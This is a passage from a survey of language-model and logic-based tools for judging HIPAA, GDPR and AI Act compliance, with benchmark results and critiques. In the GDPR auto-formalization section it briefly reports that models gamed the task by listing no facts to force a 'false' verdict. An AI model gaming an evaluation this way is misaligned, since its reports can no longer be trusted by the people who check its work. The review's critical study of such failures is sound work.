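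GoldCoin had a separate label for requirements, which it gave to the rule on psychotherapy notes. Privacy Checklist has only "permit", "prohibit" and "general definition", and a clause that says a covered entity must obtain an authorisation doesn't clearly fit any of them. Two of the researchers and a law student checked the positive and negative norms against the regulation, but the researchers don't mention checking the general definitions, so they could have missed a prohibition that GPT-4 had labelled as a general definition.

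A wrong label does less damage in a checklist than in GoldCoin. If GoldCoin mislabels a clause, the models train on a story with the wrong verdict, or on no story. A mislabeled clause in the checklist still has its original text, so a keyword search can find it.

The number of norms doesn't mean much. DeYoung and colleagues' hand translation has far fewer norms than either, because one formula can cover many subparagraphs. A better way to compare two translations would be to count how often they lead to different verdicts on the same disclosure.

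### Following references from rule to rule

*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) presents RefWalk, a system that does follow references. Ju and Lee developed it on 12 Korean documents, most of them about publicly funded research. Among these documents, a statute leaves details to a decree, the decree leaves further details to ministry notices, and a manual explains the procedure, so the answer to one question can depend on several of them.

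A program finds the references by matching standard phrases, without a language model. For example, it turns "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" into a link from the statute to the decree. When asked a question, RefWalk first summarises the question's topic and conditions. It searches for similar articles and adds those one reference away from the best matches, at a reduced score. It then ranks all of these articles three times, against the original question, the summary, and both together.

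RefWalk combines the three rankings by taking the highest value of 1/(60 + rank) for each article. An article that comes first in one ranking and fiftieth in the other two therefore ranks above one that comes fifteenth in all three. The usual method, adding the values, would reverse that order. Ju and Lee prefer the highest value because the wording of a question may give no hint of an important exception, which then ranks well only in the comparison with the summary.

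On average, RefWalk's top ten results contained 63.8 per cent of the articles needed, compared with 57.9 per cent for an ordinary search with reranking. RefWalk found all the articles needed for only 45.9 per cent of the 231 questions. That share fell to 10.5 per cent for the hardest questions, which combined conditions with complications such as rules in several documents. HIPAA cases can also depend on several rules. Li and colleagues count 4.6 relevant norms per real court case, compared with 1.1 per GoldCoin story.

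Ju and Lee also tried 100 questions based on HIPAA. Keyword search alone found 94 per cent of the relevant rules and RefWalk found 99 per cent. They attribute this to HIPAA's "flat" structure, but HIPAA has 761 cross-references, so it isn't flat. The questions may have been easy because Ju and Lee generated them with a method designed to extract rules from regulations. Such questions probably resemble the clauses more than a court case would. Their measure also reflects only whether the right rule is among the ten results. The other nine can still mislead the model, as irrelevant clauses did in Privacy Checklist.

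RefWalk also requires the model to list rule numbers and put each claim under the rule it comes from, instead of adding citations after writing an answer. On the HIPAA questions, this raised the F1 score for citations from 73.3 to 85.3 with the larger of two open models. This citation format could help with GoldCoin's problem of correct verdicts based on the wrong clause.

The format also makes the model more cautious. On the Korean questions, the share of its citations that were correct rose from 57.0 to 68.0 per cent, but the share of needed citations it gave fell from 56.3 to 53.6 per cent. Ju and Lee accept the drop because a missed citation "merely results in an incomplete answer", while a false one is dangerous. This makes sense for someone looking up research rules, but less sense for deciding whether a hospital may disclose a record, because missing a prohibition can change the answer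 from "prohibited" to "permitted".

### An agent that consults a summary of HIPAA

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses retrieval to check its own output. Its AI agents analyse why an insurer might refuse to pay a medical claim and write a report for billing staff. Before the report is released, fixed rules remove identifiers, and then a language model checks it against passages retrieved from a summary of the Privacy Rule and against a short GDPR checklist.

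On 100 synthetic claims, the system removed all 280 identifiers it detected. Of these, 138 were insurers' names, 141 were claim numbers, and only one matched a pattern for patient information. The fixed rules removed them without any legal reasoning. The language model then approved 98 of the 100 reports, but Campos and colleagues didn't plant any violations, so the approvals don't show whether the model would detect one.

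One report printed by Campos and colleagues shows why citations need checking. The agent advised against sharing the report outside the organisation, and cited a passage about disclosing only the minimum necessary information. The printed part lists situations in which the minimum-necessary standard does not apply, such as disclosures to a provider for treatment, and contains no rule that a report must stay inside the organisation. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't establish legal compliance by itself, and that the system depends on how complete and current its documents are.

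### Updating the checklist when the law changes

A checklist ought to be easier to update than a trained model. The maintainer edits the checklist once, and every model that consults it gets the new version, including commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. Ju and Lee make a similar claim for RefWalk, whose program can extract the references again after an amendment. But a checklist needs several extra prompts for every case.

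HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) shows what an update involves. The rule takes up 91 pages of the Federal Register. It prohibited disclosures for investigations into lawful reproductive health care and changed other provisions to match. A federal court in Texas vacated most of the rule in June 2025.

A correct update keeps some of the 2024 changes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Amended Judgment* (2025) leaves in place the changes to section 164.520, which covers the privacy notices that patients receive, except for three provisions that it cancels. HHS has confirmed that the other notice changes remain in effect and set 16 February 2026 as the compliance deadline. A checklist therefore also needs dates, because a clause can be valid law before anyone has to comply with it.

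For a checklist like Li and colleagues', the maintainer would remove the prohibition and then look for every provision that mentions it, which the recorded cross-references make easier. The opening words of section 164.512, which covers disclosures to the police, courts and public health authorities, mention the prohibition. Because each leaf includes the text above it, the maintainer would have to rebuild every leaf in that section and check GPT-4's labels for them.

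Downloading the regulation again wouldn't be enough, because the eCFR's text of 164.512 still didn't reflect the ruling in August 2026. Someone has to follow the courts as well as the regulations, and more rulings may follow the first. Georgetown Law's *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*, a page that tracks the case, lists a notice of appeal in August 2025 from outside parties who wanted to join the case, and an appellate order in September.

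To update a model trained in GoldCoin's way, developers would have to do the same legal research, then discard the stories based on cancelled clauses, generate new ones where the wording had changed, and retrain from the original model. Generating stories takes little work, but the developers would have to repeat the training for every model they use and then test whether verdicts on unrelated clauses had changed. Anyone can read a checklist to confirm that an old rule is gone, but they couldn't confirm this by reading the model's weights.

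However, editing a checklist doesn't change what the model learned in training. GPT-4-turbo judged 86.9 per cent of the court cases correctly without seeing any clauses, so it had evidently learned a good deal about HIPAA already. A model that had learned the 2024 prohibition might still apply it after the maintainer deleted it from the checklist. The program would discard the deleted clause if the model proposed it by number, but the rule could still influence the model's verdict. Li and colleagues didn't test this. A researcher could do so by giving a model the same disclosure with and without the prohibition in the checklist and comparing the verdicts.

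## How can the GDPR be applied when it states principles and the facts are incomplete?

The GDPR is harder to translate into rules than HIPAA because many of its conditions require judgment. A short description of a case also rarely contains all the facts needed for that judgment.

### Why the GDPR is harder to write as information flows

The GDPR governs all processing of personal data, not just information flows. A gym that keeps a former member's health questionnaire for ten years may breach the storage limitation principle without sending it to anyone. The five parameters of contextual integrity can't describe this breach because there is no recipient or transmission. Failing to act can also be a breach, such as when an organization ignores a valid request to erase data.

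The logic that connects the main requirements is fairly simple. Let b₁ to b₆ be the six lawful bases in Article 6, and q₁ to q₇ the seven principles in Article 5. Any processing of personal data then has to satisfy at least this condition:

(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ b₆) ∧ (q₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ … ∧ q₇)

Under the GDPR, processing needs only one lawful basis but must meet every principle. Barth and colleagues' combining rule for HIPAA works the same way. However, most of HIPAA's negative norms are irrelevant to any given disclosure, while the GDPR's principles apply to all processing, so a program can't skip any of them. One of these principles, data minimisation, depends on how much data the purpose needs, which no database records.

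The sixth lawful basis, legitimate interests, is harder still because it includes a balancing test between those interests and the data subject's.

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a formula can hide this test. In one case, Anna orders an asthma inhaler from an online pharmacy and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. A language model listed the facts of the case and included the statement that Anna's rights did not override the pharmacy's legitimate interests. Other models checked the list and approved it.

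A rule that uses this "fact" would permit the marketing emails by valid logic, but only because the model had assumed the result of the balancing test. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the unticked box contradicts that assumption. The pharmacy's lawyer could reply that the GDPR's preamble accepts direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. The formula can only record the outcome of that argument.

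### DAPRECO and the enforceable specification

DAPRECO is the most comprehensive translation of the GDPR into logic. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) describes it as a set of 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, which define when one thing counts as another in law.

One constitutive rule in DAPRECO connects Article 5, which requires processing to be lawful, with the lawful basis of consent in Article 6. DAPRECO uses an existing vocabulary of GDPR concepts, PrOnto, which has a yes-or-no field for lawfulness but doesn't specify when the field should be yes. The rule sets the field to yes if the data subject has consented to the purpose of the processing.

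The total of 966 rules makes the translation look more detailed than it is. For every obligation and permission, Robaldo and colleagues add a constitutive rule that records who holds it, so that other rules can refer to that obligation or permission. These additions probably account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) reports that DAPRECO's developers claim to cover most of the GDPR except Articles 51 to 76, which mainly concern the supervisory authorities and how they cooperate. But a formula for an article doesn't necessarily let a program decide whether someone has complied with it. The consent rule, for example, takes as given that the person consented.

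Hublet and colleagues wanted a version that software could enforce while a system runs. Their enforcer watches what the system does and can block some actions and trigger others. They illustrate this with a simple policy:

uses(app, data, user, purpose) → ONCE consent(user, app, purpose)

Under the policy, an app may use a person's data for a given purpose only if the person has consented to that use. If the log contains no consent, the enforcer blocks the use. The enforcer can also make a system erase data, so it can handle some duties that involve no information flow. This policy is much simpler than the GDPR, since it omits the other five lawful bases and the right to withdraw consent.

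A program converted all 966 DAPRECO formulas into this kind of logic. Hublet and colleagues then reworked the provisions that DAPRECO covers in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17, and found many errors. Article 7(1), for example, requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In the converted formula, this duty arose only if the consent and the processing happened at the same moment. A shop that used a customer's data on Friday would not have had to demonstrate that she consented on Monday. Adding "ONCE" before the consent condition corrected this.

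Legal experts had already validated DAPRECO's version of Article 7(1). Hublet and colleagues think the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the symbols meant and because the logic represents time in a complicated way. The error may partly come from the conversion, because DAPRECO's logic lacked a complete formal semantics (an exact account of what its formulas mean) and Hublet and colleagues had to reconstruct one from written descriptions. They also had no legal experts on their project.

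Even the corrected formula depends on the system reporting whether the controller can demonstrate consent, which is the legal question under Article 7(1). Narrower projects can avoid some of these difficulties. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) describes a program that stores the features of a consent form as facts and checks them against the GDPR's requirements for consent. Forms suit this method because a program can detect whether a box was pre-ticked.

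### Translations drafted by language models

Nguyen and colleagues tried to automate the translation. One language model drafted a case about a GDPR article, along with a rule and a list of facts, and four others scored the draft for realism, format, logic and law. The 400 drafts with an average score above 70 out of 100 went to human reviewers, who selected the 120 clearest and sorted them into good and bad translations. A legal expert then checked the reviewers' work.

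The good translations were mostly of rights with a short list of explicit conditions. Article 20, for example, gives people the right to take their data to another service. The model's translation correctly required a request, data about the requester, automated processing, and a basis in consent or contract. It also included the exception for requests that would harm other people's rights.

Translations failed more often on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties to act. In one case, a factory hires an outside health provider to examine its workers. The provider may process their medical data under the health care exception in Article 9, but the factory's personnel department also wants the workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The model treated the programme as a single activity and extended the provider's exception to the employer. Each controller needs its own justification,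 so the correct verdict was that the employer could not use the data.

All these mistakes had passed the automatic checks. The reviewers had also selected cases with little ambiguity, so an unselected sample would probably contain more problems.

The rules also treat any fact missing from the list as not established. This is reasonable for exceptions, since a company that relies on one should normally have to show that it applies. But it makes the verdict depend on which facts someone chose to list. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models sometimes exploited this by listing no facts at all to get a "false" verdict.

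### ContextLens and its order of precedence

Three of the Privacy Checklist researchers and several new colleagues took a different approach to missing facts in ContextLens, released in April 2026. A language model answers small questions about a case, and fixed rules combine its answers into a verdict. Li and colleagues sorted the GDPR's articles into four levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

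1. Applicability scope: Articles 2 and 3.
2. Special conditions: Articles 8 to 11, 44 and 86 to 89, which cover subjects such as children, health data, transfers abroad and employment.
3. Common provisions: the lawful bases in Article 6, most of the rights of data subjects, and Articles 40 and 42.
4. General principles: Article 5.

For each provision, the model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". The rules work out a result for each level and settle conflicts between levels by order of precedence. If they find nothing that permits the processing, the verdict is "prohibited".

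Lawyers let a specific rule override a general one only when the two conflict, and many of the GDPR's rules apply together. Li and colleagues let Article 9, on special categories of data, override Article 6, though they acknowledge that some scholars think both apply. The EU's Court of Justice agreed with those scholars in 2023, when it held in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* that health data processed under Article 9's health care exception also need a lawful basis in Article 6.

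Putting Article 5 last is riskier because its principles bind every controller, whereas Li and colleagues describe general principles as guidelines for resolving conflicts. A hospital with a valid Article 9 exception still breaks the law if it sends far more of a patient's file than the recipient needs.

In one of ContextLens's failed cases, a doctor's website has no privacy policy, and the correct label is "prohibited". DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified a contract as a lawful basis the doctor could rely on, but it also identified a violation of his duty of transparency. ContextLens still returned "permitted".

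The choice of articles is also odd. The only ones listed as obligations of controllers and processors are Articles 40 and 42, on codes of conduct and certification, which are voluntary. The list omits Article 32, on security, and Article 33, on reporting data breaches to the authorities.

Li and colleagues adapted an online compliance questionnaire for the EU's AI Act. The model answers ten multiple-choice questions about the AI system and the organisation, and a program determines the verdict from those answers.

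### Results by model

Li and colleagues tested ContextLens on 600 AI Act cases and 628 GDPR cases from PrivaCI-Bench. The table compares ContextLens with directly asking each model for a verdict.

| Model (accuracy, %) | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 54.6 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
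| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| o3-mini | 84.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |

Every model improved on the AI Act, and every model except Llama got worse on the GDPR. GPT-4o-mini gained 17 points on the AI Act but got two fewer GDPR cases right. Its average over the two laws, 90.0 per cent, was still the highest that Li and colleagues report, but its lead over the trained Context Reasoner, which averaged 88.3 per cent, came entirely from the AI Act.

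With ContextLens, accuracy on the GDPR cases fell most for models that reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 got 60 fewer cases right. Since 478 of the 628 cases are prohibited, a program that always answered "prohibited" would score 76.1 per cent, only about 5 points below DeepSeek-R1.

Most models did poorly on the AI Act without help, so they had more room to improve. That law also fits a questionnaire about product categories better than the GDPR fits a list of yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' losses partly to overthinking. DeepSeek-R1, for example, repeatedly reversed its conclusion about whether the doctor's website needed the data for a contract. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

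Some of the figures in the table are also less reliable than they appear. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o three more times on the GDPR cases, its average was 86.3 per cent, 3 points below its score in the table. GPT-4o-mini's average was almost the same as its table score. The paper also compares ContextLens with retrieval, but it lists the same retrieval scores under different models in different places, so that comparison is hard to use.

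ContextLens also costs more to run. For a GDPR case, the average input grows from about 150 tokens (pieces of words) to about 3,000.

### How many facts are missing

According to Li and colleagues, nearly every benchmark case is incomplete. They counted the provisions that a model marked as uncertain. In GDPR cases, the average was 4.9 for Llama-3.1, 5.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.5 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. All three models marked at least one provision as uncertain in more than 98 per cent of cases.

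These counts include many facts that don't matter. For the GDPR, GPT-4o-mini was unsure about codes of conduct or certification in at least 90 per cent of cases. Few descriptions of a privacy dispute would mention those voluntary schemes, and few verdicts would depend on them. For the AI Act, Li and colleagues count "none of the above" as a sign of missing information, although it can be a complete answer, for example when a system belongs to none of the listed high-risk categories.

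Two graduate students with a legal background reviewed samples of the unknowns and almost always agreed that the information was missing. The three models agreed much less with one another on the GDPR, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Each model can evidently list plausible gaps in a case, but a user who switched models would get a different list.

It's also unclear how much the gaps cause errors. When GPT-4o-mini got a case wrong, it was unsure about a lawful basis 69 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when it got the case right. The difference was only 5 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and almost zero for Llama-3.1.

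### A child's consent

A single missing fact can change a verdict. In Li and colleagues' opening example, someone agrees to ChatGPT's terms and conditions, and most models would judge the consent valid. But Li and colleagues argue that if the user is a child under 13 in the EU, the consent is not a lawful basis, and the processing is lawful only if the child's guardians authorise it.

Article 8 of the GDPR supports the first claim. When an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a child can give that consent from the age of 16. Member states may lower this age, but not below 13, so a child under 13 can't give valid consent to such a service anywhere in the EU. Someone with parental responsibility has to give or authorise it.

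The example still simplifies the law. The general age limit is 16, but a country may lower it to as little as 13, so a 14-year-old can consent in a country that chose 13 but not in one that kept 16. A program given only the child's age would also need the country.

Article 8 applies only when the service relies on consent, so the claim that only a guardian's consent could make the processing lawful goes too far. A provider could instead try to rely on a contract or on legitimate interests, though either might fail. The validity of a child's contract depends on national law, and Article 6 calls for particular care with legitimate interests when the data subject is a child. Agreeing to terms and conditions also looks more like entering a contract than giving the specific consent that the GDPR requires.

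### Should "not sure" count as a violation?

In another benchmark case, Microsoft updated its privacy policy and told all its users by email and on its website. The changes clarified existing practices and did not reduce anyone's rights. The benchmark labels this "permitted", but Gemini-2.5-Flash with ContextLens classified it as "prohibited".

Gemini answered "no" to legal obligation and "no" to consent, because the case doesn't mention that users agreed. It answered "not sure" to contract, because the case doesn't describe Microsoft's contract with its users or whether the processing was necessary for it. It found no other provision that clearly permitted the processing, so the rules produced a finding that Microsoft had violated Article 6(1)(a), the consent basis.

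This conclusion misreads the structure of Article 6, which lists consent as one of six alternative legal bases. A controller that relies on another basis doesn't violate the law by lacking consent. An "or" statement is true if any part of it is true, and false only if every part is false. If the answer is "no" for consent, "not sure" for contract, and not "yes" for any other basis, the correct result is "unknown".

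The question was also poorly posed. A lawful basis justifies a particular processing activity, and the case doesn't specify which activity is at issue. If the new policy only clarified what Microsoft already did, the update didn't necessarily require a new basis. The description doesn't support either the "permitted" label or a verdict of "prohibited", though Li and colleagues defend Gemini's reasoning and suggest that "prohibited" may be correct.

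They give two reasons for treating uncertain cases as prohibited. They think that wrongly permitting a violation does more damage than wrongly flagging a lawful act, and that a "prohibited" verdict based on uncertainty should lead to a human audit. The GDPR's accountability principle gives some further support, since it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

These arguments work best for a system that is about to act. If an email assistant can't find a lawful basis for sending a customer's file to another company, it should hold the file and ask. But if a summary of a past event doesn't mention a contract, that doesn't mean the controller failed to demonstrate anything, because nobody has asked the controller. Even when a system is about to act, refusing can be more dangerous, so DeYoung and colleagues suggested that hospital software grant access in uncertain cases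 and leave the check to a later audit.

In Li and colleagues' figures, 130 GDPR verdicts across six models were indeterminate, meaning that the rules neither clearly permitted nor clearly prohibited the processing. The default verdict, "prohibited", was correct for about 68 of them, or 52 per cent, as calculated from the reported accuracies. That is well below the 76 per cent of all GDPR cases that are prohibited, so an indeterminate verdict was not a sign of a violation. For DeepSeek-R1, the default was correct in only 7 of 26 cases.

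However, the default explains only a small part of the reasoning models' losses. Without its 31 indeterminate cases, Gemini-2.5-Flash would score 85.1 per cent, still 7 points below its score without ContextLens. The 31 may not include cases like Microsoft's, in which the rules treated a "no" on one basis as a violation even though another basis was uncertain.

ContextLens could report "unknown" as a separate verdict and list the facts needed to settle the question. The *reduce* algorithm of Datta and colleagues already does something similar for HIPAA. But a benchmark that accepts only "permitted", "prohibited" and "not applicable" would count every "unknown" as wrong.

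### Adding the missing facts

ContextLens assumes that nobody can supply more information, whereas *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone can. Its framework, Camber, uses a language model to add details to a case before another model judges whether sharing is appropriate, rather than whether it is lawful.

In one case, an insurance agent sends her clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The correct label is "inappropriate", but Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the message appropriate, on the assumption that the company had standard security protocols. The case doesn't mention any protocols, or whether the coworker needed the information.

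Yi and colleagues used 986 cases based on PrivacyLens, and sharing the information was appropriate in half of them. Without extra details, Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed only 69.0 per cent of the appropriate flows. A small change to the prompt, adding an instruction to consider privacy norms, cut this to 40.6 per cent.

They compared three ways of adding details, and the table gives Gemini's F1 score for each, averaged over the types of detail they tried.

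| Details added | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 76.8 |
| Neutral details, such as a person's job | 76.9 |
| Details about one of the five parameters, chosen to fit the correct label | 88.5 |
| Details about an assumption that models tend to make, chosen to fit the correct label | 90.9 |

Neutral details made almost no difference on average. Details about consent helped most, raising F1 to 95.3.

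These gains are larger than an agent could expect in practice. The model that wrote the useful details knew the correct label and had to make appropriate cases look more appropriate and inappropriate cases less so. It was told to avoid giveaway words such as "sensitive", but a statement that the person consented still reveals a lot about the label. Yi and colleagues say that these additions don't imitate real answers from users, which could make a case look more or less appropriate. The experiment does show that models can use a decisive fact when they have one.

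Identifying the decisive fact is harder. Yi and colleagues recorded the assumptions in Gemini's explanations, such as that a recipient was authorised to see the data. Clarifying an assumption that appeared in an explanation helped no more than clarifying one that didn't. An agent that bases its questions on its own explanation may therefore ask the wrong ones.

For legal cases, the structure of the law is a better guide. In the Microsoft case, an agent should first ask which processing activity is in question and then which lawful basis Microsoft relies on. It has no reason to ask whether Microsoft holds a voluntary certificate, even if the article on certification is marked "not sure".

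## How well do models judge real legal cases?

Context Reasoner and ContextLens both took their test cases from PrivaCI-Bench, where some scores look high. GPT-4o-mini, for example, judges 92 per cent of the GDPR cases correctly without help. How impressive that is depends on where the cases came from and how many share the same answer.

### The cases and their labels

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,348 cases under three laws, plus 69 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that involve other US law, such as constitutional limits on police searches.

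| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | US court decisions, from GoldCoin |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | Prohibited: case databases and enforcement trackers. Permitted: privacy policies and generated stories |
| AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | Stories by GPT-4o |
| Other US law | 11 | 58 | 0 | ACLU |

GoldCoin's test set had 214 HIPAA cases, three more than the table shows. The table's count is probably too low, because the published HIPAA scores correspond to whole numbers of cases only if the models judged all 214.

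The HIPAA labels come from court rulings. In the GDPR set, a case's label depends on its source. Every real dispute is a violation, so the set has no real case in which a court or regulator found the processing lawful. For permitted cases, Li and colleagues used passages from companies' privacy policies, reasoning that global companies write these carefully to meet regional standards. But a policy records what a company promises, and nobody has ruled on whether the practice is lawful. One of the two policy collections, OPP-115, was published in 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply, though Li and colleagues dropped the policies in it that had no link to a GDPR provision.

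The AI Act had no court cases yet, so Li and colleagues used an online compliance questionnaire. They listed 3,000 possible sequences of answers, used the questionnaire's result for each as the label, and had GPT-4o write a matching story. They call the questionnaire official, but its host website belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 30 cases under each law and agreed with 97 to 100 per cent of the labels.

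### Understanding a flow and judging it

A model might give a wrong verdict because it misread who sent what to whom. To test for this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o break each case into single information flows and record the parameters of each flow, such as the recipient. They turned the results into 147,840 multiple-choice questions about these parameters, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

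The questions come in three versions. The wrong answers are the terms least similar in meaning to the right one in the easy version, random terms in the medium version, and the most similar terms in the hard version. On the HIPAA cases, five models averaged 92 per cent on the easy questions, 86 per cent on the medium ones and 67 per cent on the hard ones. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Some of the hard questions may be unfair, because a term so close in meaning to the right answer may also be acceptable, and the answer key is GPT-4o's interpretation of the case.

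The evidence is mixed for Li and colleagues' conclusion that better understanding of the context improves legal judgment. Qwen2.5-7B answered 82 per cent of the HIPAA questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 73 per cent, yet Llama gave more correct HIPAA verdicts under all three prompts tested.

A separate experiment supports their conclusion better. Adding the correct parameters to the prompt raised accuracy, especially on the HIPAA and ACLU cases, and adding the applicable legal clauses as well raised it further. However, the clauses may partly give away the answer, since a case the law doesn't cover has no applicable clauses.

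### What the same answer every time would score

The table shows the models' accuracy when Li and colleagues simply asked them for a verdict. For comparison, it also shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common answer for each law.

| Accuracy (%) | HIPAA | GDPR | AI Act | ACLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 50.0 | 78.5 | 34.3 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 44.9 |
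| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 89.0 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 85.3 | 61.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.1 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 72.9 | 65.2 |

On the ACLU cases, every model did worse than a program that always answers "prohibited". On the GDPR cases, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat that program by only 2 points.

Even GPT-4o-mini's 92 per cent accuracy on the GDPR doesn't show which kind of case it gets wrong, because Li and colleagues don't report GDPR results by class. It got 250 cases wrong. If all of them were lawful, it recognised only 63 per cent of the lawful cases. If all of them were violations, it recognised every lawful case and missed 10 per cent of the violations. A system with the first pattern of errors would handle someone's data very differently from one with the second.

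GoldCoin's HIPAA compliance test has 87 permitted disclosures and 20 prohibited ones, so a program that always answers "permitted" gets 87 of the 107 cases right, or 81.3 per cent. The four models trained with GoldCoin's method did worse, getting between 74 and 85 cases right.

Macro-F1 exposes the trick. F1 combines precision P (the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right) with recall R (the share of the cases of that kind that it finds):

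F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that labels every disclosure as permitted has a precision of 81.3 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent for permitted disclosures, so its F1 for them is 89.7 per cent. Its F1 for prohibited disclosures is 0 because it never identifies one. The average of the two F1 scores is about 45 per cent, well below the trained GoldCoin models' scores of 59 to 67 per cent.

Hu and colleagues used 150 permitted and 478 prohibited GDPR cases for testing. Always answering "prohibited" on these cases scores 76 per cent on accuracy but only 43 per cent on macro-F1.

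A model's general tendency to answer yes or no can therefore be mistaken for legal skill. A model that tends to find violations will score well on the GDPR and badly on HIPAA, and a permissive model will do the opposite, even if neither understands either law.

### Why one set is mostly lawful and the other mostly unlawful

The imbalance probably reflects how each kind of case becomes public. American courts have generally held that HIPAA gives patients no right to sue over a violation, as a federal appeals court did in *Acara v. Banks* (2006). Patients can instead complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which settles most complaints without a trial.

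HIPAA therefore tends to reach a court as a side issue in another dispute. In an injury lawsuit, for example, the defendant may demand the plaintiff's medical records, and the judge must decide whether the hospital may hand them over. The Privacy Rule allows many such disclosures. A hospital that has plainly broken the Rule is more likely to settle with the department, and its case then never enters a collection of court decisions.

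The GDPR cases come largely from enforcement, and a tracker of fines lists only violations. The ACLU also selects its cases, taking those in which it thinks someone's rights are at stake.

The sources also differ in style. The prohibited GDPR cases are short accounts of complaints, while many of the permitted ones are passages from privacy policies. A model could often tell them apart by style, without applying the GDPR. This may help explain why one version of Context Reasoner scored 92 per cent on these cases, while another version scored only 63 per cent on new, evenly balanced GDPR cases, where a single model had written both the permitted and the prohibited ones.

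None of these collections resembles a hospital's ordinary disclosures, nearly all of which are lawful, and this difference affects how useful a model's warnings are. In the Privacy Checklist tests, Llama-3 with keyword search caught nine of the 20 prohibited disclosures and wrongly flagged six of the other 194 cases, so 60 per cent of its warnings were right.

Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 disclosures, of which 100 are unlawful. At the same error rates, the model would catch 45 of the unlawful ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 of the lawful ones. Only about one in 70 warnings would be correct, and staff might soon stop reading them.

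### Newer models on the HIPAA cases

*Privacy Conductor*, by Ryan Thornton and colleagues, repeated the HIPAA test in 2026 with seven configurations of Anthropic and OpenAI models: Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Each configuration judged all 214 cases once.

The prompt gave the case narrative along with the sender, recipient, data subject, information type, purpose and any consent. It also included an instruction not to assume facts that the case didn't state. Privacy Checklist had found that GPT-4 tended to treat unstated conditions as met, and this instruction addresses that mistake.

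GPT-5.4-mini did best, with 188 cases right, or 87.8 per cent. But it labelled 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures as permitted, and it identified at most nine correctly, since it may have labelled some of the rest as "not applicable". Its overall score is below the 90.7 per cent that a program could get while missing every violation.

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo for Privacy Checklist on what appear to be the same cases. It got 186 right when simply asked for a verdict and 192 with keyword search. DeepSeek-R1 got 191 right in the PrivaCI-Bench tests. The best results from 2024, 2025 and 2026 are within four cases of one another.

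The evidence is too weak to conclude that two years of progress made no difference. The prompts differed, and a score of about 88 per cent on 214 cases has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way. GPT-4-turbo's results by class are unpublished, so the newer model may have caught more or fewer violations than GPT-4-turbo did. If some rulings depended on facts that the summaries leave out, no model could score much higher, however well it knew the law.

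The GDPR results are similar, though. In the ContextLens tests, GPT-5 scored 87.6 per cent when asked directly, lower than the older GPT-4o-mini's 92.2 per cent.

Thornton and colleagues take the court cases as further support for their paper's main claim, that models shouldn't decide who receives a document. Their main experiment used a synthetic clinic, where a model had to guess from a document's contents which staff the clinic allowed to see it. More capable models can't solve that problem, because the contents don't determine the clinic's choice. In the court cases, however, the Privacy Rule is public and a judge reached an answer. The 11 errors show that the best of these models missed many violations, but a better model might catch them.

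### How much 20 cases can show

The 20 prohibited disclosures are the most important part of the HIPAA test, and there are too few of them to measure much. If GPT-5.4-mini caught n₁ = 9 of n = 20, the share it caught is p = 0.45. A standard estimate of the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 per cent confidence interval (z = 1.96) for the model's true rate of catching such violations runs from 26 to 66 per cent.

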